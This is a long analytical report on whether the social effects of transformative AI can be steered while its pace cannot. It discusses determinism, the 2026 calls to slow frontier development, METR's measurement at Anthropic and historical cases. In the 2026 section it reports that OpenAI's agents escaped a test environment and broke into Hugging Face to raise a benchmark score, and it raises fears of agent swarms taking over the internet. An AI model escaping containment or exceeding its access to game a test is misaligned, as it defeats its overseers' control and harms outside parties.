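# Can the social consequences of transformative AI be steered if its pace cannot?

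## What does it mean to steer AI's consequences but not its pace?

Many people who follow artificial intelligence believe that nobody can do much to slow its progress, but that societies can still decide how that progress affects them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the progress of the underlying technology "inexorable", but argued that people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how AI reaches society. Amodei has since shifted his view on speed, but the position does not depend on his support.

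Steering here means changing a technology's social effects by deliberate collective choice while its overall pace stays the same. An employer may choose to keep her staff after buying a machine that could replace them, but a competitor can undo that choice by undercutting her. A law or an industry-wide union contract binds the competitor too. The usual means of steering are therefore institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and the organisations that enforce them, such as courts, unions and regulators.

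### How large a change

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Readers kept taking it to mean something smaller, which Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed on popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To correct the misreading, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the original industrial revolution than they did after the Black Death or the two world wars.

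If transformative AI is defined by its effects, whether a system counts depends partly on what people do with it. A system that could do most jobs would probably not qualify if every government kept it out of every workplace. Karnofsky added a second definition that mostly describes abilities. AI could meet it, for example, by performing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires machines that do every economically valuable task better than people and that would, "if implemented", automate all human labour. Economists who study the subject often take the abilities as given and ask what would follow from them. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe a conference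 in September 2025 at which they asked the speakers to assume that such a technology existed and to think through the consequences in their own fields.

The phrase "if implemented" leaves room for steering. Even a definition of transformative AI by its effects specifies only how large the change is. A change the size of the industrial revolution could bring a three-day working week or mass unemployment, and either would count as transformative.

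### Pace and adoption are different quantities

Pace is how quickly the most advanced AI systems become more capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks it by the length of the tasks that models succeed at in half of their attempts, where length is how many hours a skilled person would need. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

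None of that measures how many people use the models, or for what. Deployment is putting an AI system to use in a particular task, workplace or service. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries once it exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into stages: invention of new methods, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption and diffusion. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example. Building the next large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool widely is diffusion. It may take months to finish the model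 but years for law firms to take up the tool.

So far AI's economic effects have not kept up with its pace. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the computing power used for frontier models doubles every six months, yet the economic effects outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing have been disappointing. The economic studies behind this assessment date from 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. But the reasons for the gap look likely to last. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who shows that even unlimited machine intelligence would not change much until physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption had taken place. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical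 trials still take years.

A rule can change AI's consequences without changing its pace. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Nobody can fully explain why a present-day model decides as it does, so the law keeps such models out of mortgage assessment. The law doesn't affect the training of the next model, because the developer sells the same general system to programmers, hospitals and advertisers. Bans on legal advice from AI work in the same way. But a society can also steer badly, and Kapoor and colleagues cite these bans as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

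Steering how AI is used can still affect its pace. Sales pay for research, so if governments closed off enough profitable uses, there would be less money for the next model and the frontier would slow. Restricting the use of AI in AI research itself would slow the frontier directly, even if the rule only kept AI systems from writing code and running experiments inside the leading laboratories. Restricting most other single uses, from mortgages to marking homework, would hardly affect the frontier.

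### What people can steer

Three features of a technology's use are open to choice even when its capabilities are not.

Method is how people use the technology in a task. A phone company can have a language model draft replies to customers' complaints for a clerk to check and send, or it can let the model answer the customers directly and dismiss the clerk. The model and the complaints are the same in both cases.

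Scope is the set of uses that rules allow, limit or forbid. A school that lets pupils practise French with a chatbot but forbids it in the exam has set a scope. The mortgage rule does the same for a whole industry.

Beneficiaries are the people who receive the income, services and other gains. If an accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the hours, the owners can keep the saving as profit, the staff can work a shorter week for the same pay, the clients can pay lower fees, or the state can tax the profit and spend it on people with no connection to the firm. Amodei's sentence about the bus covered applications and rollout but not beneficiaries. He had addressed them by January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted governments to redistribute wealth through progressive taxes, possibly targeting the outsize profits he expected AI companies to make.

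These choices interact. When the phone company dismisses its clerk, its decision about method also moves her wages to the owners, unless another rule prevents this. Taxes depend least on the other choices, since a government can change who ends up with the money without telling workplaces how to organise themselves. Amodei's remaining item, the order in which people build things, concerns what researchers work on, and it affects which methods and uses are available. His main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If it succeeded, a lender could explain a model's decision, and the mortgage rule would no longer prevent the lender from using the model.

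### Two claims inside technological determinism

Technological determinism, the view that leaves no room for steering, combines two claims that people can hold separately. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, whatever anybody wants. The usual example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a microchip, which commentators often treat as close to a law of nature. The second is that a technology, once it arrives, determines what society becomes. Karl Marx gave this claim its classic form when he wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits that remark with starting the modern debate.

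In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999) distinguished the claim that technology shapes society from the claim that technology develops on its own. They found the first partly true, since technology plainly matters to how people live together. They rejected the second and thought it did political harm, because people who believe it ask how to adapt to technical change instead of how to shape it.

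The position about the bus is nearly the reverse of theirs. On this view, technology largely follows its own course, but that course does not determine what society becomes.

It grants "much of" the claim because even Amodei did not treat the pace as wholly fixed. In the same essay he called for controls on chip exports to China. He thought these might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could "spend" on getting interpretability right before moving on to the most powerful systems. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and their rivalry to make any slowdown "essentially impossible". That rivalry is a social force rather than a technical one, so MacKenzie and Wajcman could fairly cite it in support of their argument. But unless someone can end the rivalry, a person trying to steer AI's consequences faces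 much the same problem as if physics set the pace.

Kapoor and colleagues use the word "determinism" more narrowly, for the view that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will transform society by overcoming every downstream obstacle. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and link, as an example, to another essay by Amodei, which forecasts a century's progress in a few years. Amodei's two essays are hard to reconcile completely. Rules can influence AI's effects in the gap between what a system can do and what people let it do, and if superintelligence closes that gap by itself, few ways to steer those effects remain. Kapoor and colleagues also observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, which is why those critics focus on slowing capabilities.

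### A test for historical cases

History can check the claim that people are able to steer, provided it is clear what would count as a success. A past case supports steering if it meets four conditions:

1. The same technology was available in two places, or in one place in two periods.
2. The rules about its use differed.
3. The outcomes differed, and the difference in rules was the reason.
4. The technology's general progress went on much as it would have anyway.

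It is easy to find cases that count against technological determinism but don't show anyone steering a technology's consequences. The historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off. Fighting that way required expensive horses, armour and training, and on White's account a society of landed warriors grew up to pay for them. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks but had none in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. They explain the Frankish outcome by wider conditions, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. The same device went with different societies, which is evidence that technology alone didn't fix the outcome. But this isn't an example of steering, because the story involves no rule about stirrups and nobody chose the outcome.

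An invented example shows what a pass would look like. A manufacturer sells the same self-checkout machine at the same price to supermarkets in two neighbouring countries, Arden and Brill. A typical shop in either country employs 12 cashiers for 40 hours a week, or 480 hours in all, and the machines cut the need to 320. Brill has no law on this, and its typical shop keeps eight cashiers and dismisses four. Arden requires any shop with more than ten staff to return half of the saved wages to its cashiers, so its typical shop pays 400 hours' wages for 320 hours' work. It keeps ten cashiers, each working 32 hours for 40 hours' pay, and the owner still saves 80 hours of wages a week.

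Arden and Brill had the same machine but different rules, and their outcomes differed. The law may not be the reason, because Arden may have been short of workers, in which case its shops would have kept their cashiers anyway. Arden's small shops, which the law exempts, can help show whether the law mattered. If they cut cashiers' hours and jobs as deeply as the shops in Brill did, the law probably made the difference. If they kept people on at full pay for fewer hours, as the shops covered by the law did, it probably did not.

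The remaining question is whether the law slowed progress. Arden's shops might install the machines a little more slowly, since they keep only half of the saving. The test allows for that, because the manufacturer can still release a better model every year even if one country adopts the machines more slowly. If Arden had been so large a market that the law led the manufacturer to abandon the next model, some cashiers would have kept their jobs because the technology had stalled. That would be evidence that a country can stop the technology's progress, but not that it can steer the consequences while progress continues.

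## Is the pace of AI really beyond control?

People who believe that nobody can slow AI progress may mean any of three things:

- No company or country can slow it alone, because its rivals would carry on.
- Companies and countries could slow it together, but they are unlikely to.
- Companies and countries could not slow it together even if they all wanted to.

These claims need different evidence. Competition is good evidence that acting alone won't work. Whether a coalition is likely depends on politics, which changed a good deal in 2026. Showing that no coalition could succeed would take much stronger evidence, such as a method of building frontier models so cheap and easy to hide that no inspector would ever find it. Many people who argue that the pace is fixed show only that acting alone is futile, and then treat the question as settled.

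### Why the pace looks fixed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

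The basic method is also public. Developers train a large neural network on a great deal of data with a great deal of computing power, and competent rivals know this much even though companies guard their refinements. There is also a financial incentive to continue, because developers keep spending heavily on computing power and anyone who has paid for a data centre loses money while it stands idle. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called the construction boom the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and linked roughly 40% of the stock market to hopes for AI.

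The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories would both rather develop AI slowly than race. Each can gain by racing if the other slows down, and will fall behind if it doesn't race when the other does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. This explains why neither will slow down alone, but it hardly shows that the pace is beyond control, because both would gain from an enforceable agreement to slow down.

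The United States can do more alone than any company can, because several leading laboratories operate under its laws. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). These interventions kept finished models from customers but did not stop anyone from training the next one. A government with that much power over releases could probably restrict training as well. The frontier would then slow until Chinese developers caught up, so the delay could last about as long as the American lead. Axios described Chinese models with freely downloadable weights as closing the gap.

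### What happened in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

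According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. At least some of the signatories probably have a say in how fast their companies move.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Around then, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack.

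On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): "We must slow the pace." One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. But he argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

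Under his plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would finally seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too.

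Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race could make AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. His objection is to letting the companies set the terms, though, and he holds that nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

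President Donald Trump opposed the idea. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Four days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Whatever the suit's merits, the difficulty is real, because antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back what they sell, and to a customer a joint slowdown looks much like that. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought OpenAI could work on safety without one.

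OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the best evidence from the year that a company can restrain itself under competition, but it is modest evidence. Shelving a model does not stop research on the next one, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

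The White House eventually produced an agreement, but it did not cover the speed of AI development. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

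Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), even though a summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress. That progress included steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline does not change the pace of AI, but governments would need some such channel if they later wanted to limit that pace.

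### From banned uses to a speed limit

According to ABC News, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better versions of themselves, would be harder still.

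Only the speed limit directly limits the pace of AI. Governments could agree on the two easier measures, and developers could obey both, without slowing research inside their laboratories.

Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that a country gives up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a side that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little while the other could still retaliate, but one that secretly let its AI improve itself might gain a great deal if each improvement speeds up the next. An AI treaty would therefore need better inspection than a missile treaty, and cheating would be harder to see from the air.

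Amodei's proposal for a law, published on 30 November, includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But in the same essay he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He has therefore changed his mind since January less than the headlines suggested. He now thinks that governments and companies can and should slow the development of frontier AI, but not that they can halt it.

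### METR's measurement at Anthropic

A speed limit on self-improvement would require someone to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR tried to do this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, as Bot Mutiny recounts in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

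They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The published figures come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more at the start. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

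The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models lowers the central figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure. The acceleration is clear only when one counts unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, with public models alone, one could defend the view that there was a single jump and no lasting change in speed.

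Readers also have to take a lot on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. In her account, capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

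But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so if computing power stays fixed, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

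If she is even roughly right, laboratories are under more pressure than before not to slow down alone. If a laboratory gave up AI assistance, its researchers would work at perhaps a tenth of their current speed while competitors carried on. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The same finding strengthens the case for regulating the use of AI in AI research, since a cap on the growth of training compute would have missed this acceleration. But inspectors would have to see inside the laboratories, and METR's visit showed how far off that is. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Although Anthropic's chief executive was the most prominent advocate of outside evaluators, the company still decided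 what they could check and publish. Competing companies would need inspectors who can see such secrets without passing them on, and probably a law that stops the inspected company from choosing what they investigate.

### Technologies that people held back

People have held back a workable technology before, which weakens the case that no coalition could slow AI. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced good evidence that a cloned child exists. This restraint has held without a binding world treaty or a federal ban in the United States.

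Nuclear power is a less clear-cut case. Austria built a nuclear plant but never switched it on because voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in the early 2020s. High costs caused part of this decline, so political choice doesn't explain all of it, and France and China still built many reactors. But the case shows that a rich country can turn down a working technology for decades and survive economically.

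People who doubt that societies choose their technologies, such as the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, have a good reply. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. Couples who might have wanted a clone could usually have a child another way, and a government that cloned its citizens would wait twenty years for adults no more useful to it than any others. Neither technology offered a quick advantage that rivals could not match by other means, but AI may. A company that renounces AI can hire people instead, but they are a poor substitute if AI does the same work faster and for much less money.

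In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of technological restraint, the technology governance scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint has been more common than people suppose. People remember technologies that arrived despite objections more easily than projects that governments or companies abandoned, so technology seems more unstoppable than it was. The United States, for example, spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging harbours and freeing natural gas, but ended the programme in 1977. Several countries that could have built nuclear weapons also decided against it, despite the unmatched advantage those weapons offered.

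The wider history weakens the claim that a useful technology always gets built. It is weaker evidence that people could slow AI, because it is often hard to tell a technology that people gave up from one that was never much good. Nuclear digging had a substitute too, in ordinary explosives, and a country that renounced nuclear weapons could often rely on an ally that had them for protection. None of these cases combines the three features that make AI so hard to restrain: fast returns, no cheap substitute, and several rivals who already know how to build it.

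### The premise in December 2026

No company can slow the frontier for long by itself, and the United States could do so only for about as long as its lead lasts. No binding agreement now limits how fast AI improves, and the best available measurement at a leading laboratory shows the pace rising. The premise that the pace cannot be steered is therefore right about the present and, in the long run, about either actor working alone. A coalition to slow AI looks more likely than it did in January, because the heads of rival companies now say that they want a slowdown. They still lack a willing president, a settled legal position and a working arrangement with China, so a coalition in the near future looks unlikely but far from unthinkable. The claim that no coalition could ever slow AI has little support, because people can work on the obstacles, which are political will and inspection.

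The rest of this report assumes that AI's pace is fixed, meaning that the people who want to steer its effects do not control its speed. That speed may well keep rising. This assumption is the harder test of whether steering can work, because those people will have more time if a coalition does slow frontier AI development.

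## If a technology cannot be stopped, are its effects fixed too?

Some people who think nobody can stop AI also think nobody can choose what it does to society. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that any barriers people put in the way only delay the water.

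### The argument from Mechanize

The argument that a technology cannot be stopped starts from the fact that most technologies depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and if one inventor gives up, another will probably get there soon afterwards. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

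Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. The Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, yet they had irrigation, gridded streets, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They extend the argument from technology to society, claiming that certain social structures, as well as certain tools, must appear at a given stage of development.

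Barnett and colleagues conclude from past bans and restrictions that governments cannot keep out a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues do not count nuclear power and human cloning as counterexamples because neither offered such an advantage.

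The last step of the argument is about work. A company that wants clean rooms can give its cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm, or it can use a robot that cleans alone. Even with better tools, every room still needs a person in it, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues think this applies to virtually every job, so AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and any country that refuses to adopt it will fall far behind. In their view, the only choice left is whether to speed this up.

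The room example is persuasive about method, provided the robot cleans well and cheaply. But it leaves open who owns the robots and who gets the money that used to pay the cleaners. Similarly, simultaneous invention is a good reason to think that no single inventor controls what people invent, but it is a poor guide to what happens next. Bell and Gray had the same idea for the telephone, yet its ownership differed between countries. A private near-monopoly came to run most American telephones, while in Britain the Post Office took over almost the whole network in 1912. Printing presses spread to Spain and Italy too, but Protestantism never took hold there, partly because the authorities censored what printers published.

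### Competition as the mechanism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt new technologies. His theory, military-economic adaptationism, is a better explanation than treating technology as if it had a will of its own, as determinists often have. A society can ignore a new technology or use it however it likes until another society uses it to become richer or stronger. The stronger society can then outproduce, buy out or conquer the rest, so they have to copy it or lose their resources to it. Advantageous arrangements spread this way even if most people dislike them. Leaders who see the danger coming adapt early, so the pressure also works in peacetime.

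Lynn White, the historian who traced feudalism to the stirrup, wrote that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", a point he repeated on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. From the 17th century, its Tokugawa rulers controlled gunmaking centrally and kept the samurai, a warrior class, at the top of society. Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the country lost the technology altogether. But Japan did fall far behind, and for more than 200 years the sea protected it from the consequences. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western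 industry. The Tokugawa had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as stronger countries left Japan alone.

Dafoe also argues that determinism fits large scales and long periods better than small ones. Historians who follow a few engineers through one project see quarrels, dead ends and people making decisions, while those who compare civilisations over thousands of years see simple tools giving way to complex ones nearly everywhere. Dafoe thinks both can be right, just as wind and falling stones explain the sea's ripples while the Moon explains its tides. On the scale of civilisations, Japan's isolation was a short delay. Yet several generations of Japanese spent their whole lives under it, and people who want to steer AI mostly care about the next few decades.

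If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured adoption by the yearly growth in units per person. They gauged rivalry by how concentrated the world's people, energy, iron and steel, and military resources were in a few states, on the theory that states compete harder when power is more evenly spread. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, units per person grew by an estimated 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, nearly a third faster.

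This supports Dafoe, but less firmly than one might expect from the study's roughly 80,000 observations. The concentration figure is the same for every country in a given year, so it has fewer than 200 separate values, and much else in the world changed over the same period. Milner and Solstad also measured kilometres of railway, not who owned the trains or how long the crews worked. Their evidence is that rivalry speeds up adoption, not that it determines the effects. Their theory even leaves room for resistance, because companies that stand to lose from a new technology lobby against it, and governments give in more readily when foreign threats are weak.

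### Replies to the determinists

Drago answers the Mechanize essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but built no carts, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods on their backs but did not harness them. Matthijs Maas adds in *No True Scotland* that Cahokia, in North America, was a complex and dominant society without writing. He warns against dismissing such places as not really technological civilisations, because if a society must have stone monuments and a bureaucracy to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations have them by definition.

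These cases refute the claim that every society ends up with the same tools. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, because the Aztecs' way of life did not survive the arrival of the Spanish, even if disease and the Spaniards' local allies were major causes of its collapse. Unusual arrangements last longest where rivals are far away, and no country can count on such distance with AI.

Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say that nobody can refuse a technology with a decisive advantage, but Drago thinks they judge which advantages were decisive by looking at which technologies spread. They could answer this objection by saying beforehand how large an advantage must be to count as decisive, but they don't. Drago's counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. Matt Clancy's *Are Technologies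 Inevitable?* takes a middle position. He thinks policy can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a lot, but that different histories would still have led to broadly similar technologies.

The Mechanize essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks the company needs people to believe full automation is inevitable, because AI talent is scarce and engineers with doubts are more likely to join if they think the outcome is fixed and they bear no blame. He has a stake too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI meant to help individuals keep their place in the economy. An argument can be sound even if it suits the person making it, and someone can consistently think automation is inevitable and still want it sooner. But if the engineers who join can bring full automation forward, those who decline can delay it. At least the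 date is not fixed, and a later one would give institutions longer to prepare.

How much a technology determines its social effects also depends on the kind of technology. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) distinguished technologies that require a particular political order from those that are compatible with several. Nuclear power needs central control and armed guards to prevent misuse, whereas either a village or a national company can run solar panels. Winner also discusses Friedrich Engels's claim that the machinery in a cotton mill imposes authority on the workers no matter who owns the mill, because everyone has to start and stop together. Engels had a point, but the steam engine did not determine whether the working day lasted fourteen hours or eight.

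The technology constrains some of AI's social effects more than others. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which favours a few large owners. But using the finished model does not require any particular social arrangement, so a hospital can run it under quite different rules from an advertising agency.

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, criticise philosophers of technology for concentrating too much on single devices and their immediate effects. The historian Thomas Hughes instead studied whole electricity systems. He found that people can shape a system fairly easily while it is young, but that it becomes harder to change as money, skills and organisations build up around it. He called this technological momentum. If he is right, a rule that keeps doctors in charge of diagnosis is much easier to introduce while hospitals still train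 doctors to diagnose.

Momentum can also give way to economic pressure. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. These eventually became too expensive, and in 1926 Parliament set up a board to build a national grid. Dafoe cites this as another case of competition overriding a political preference. He suspects that early choices matter less than people suppose, because the path a society took was often the more practical one anyway.

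### Noble's machine tools

In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) studied this question in a case where two methods of automating machine tools appeared at about the same time. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts, and skilled machinists had traditionally guided them by hand.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed a method called record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, then the machine played back the tape to make identical parts. The rival method, numerical control, didn't need a machinist to make the first part. Engineers turned a drawing of the part into a mathematical description, worked out the cutting tool's path and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Record-playback multiplied a machinist's skill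 but still depended on it, whereas numerical control allowed managers to move the planning to programmers in an office.

Numerical control won with the backing of the US Air Force, not in an open market. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first machine three years later. Only one toolmaker invested its own money, so the Air Force offered to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology. With the government paying, toolmakers had little reason to make a version that small workshops could afford. The Air Force also pushed its preferred programming language until it became the industry standard, which held back simpler languages for a decade.

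A sociologist who surveyed larger workshops in the late 1960s found that planning and control had moved from the shop floor to the office. A determinist would call this an effect of automation, but Noble argued that the people with the power to choose had picked the kind of automation that would have this effect.

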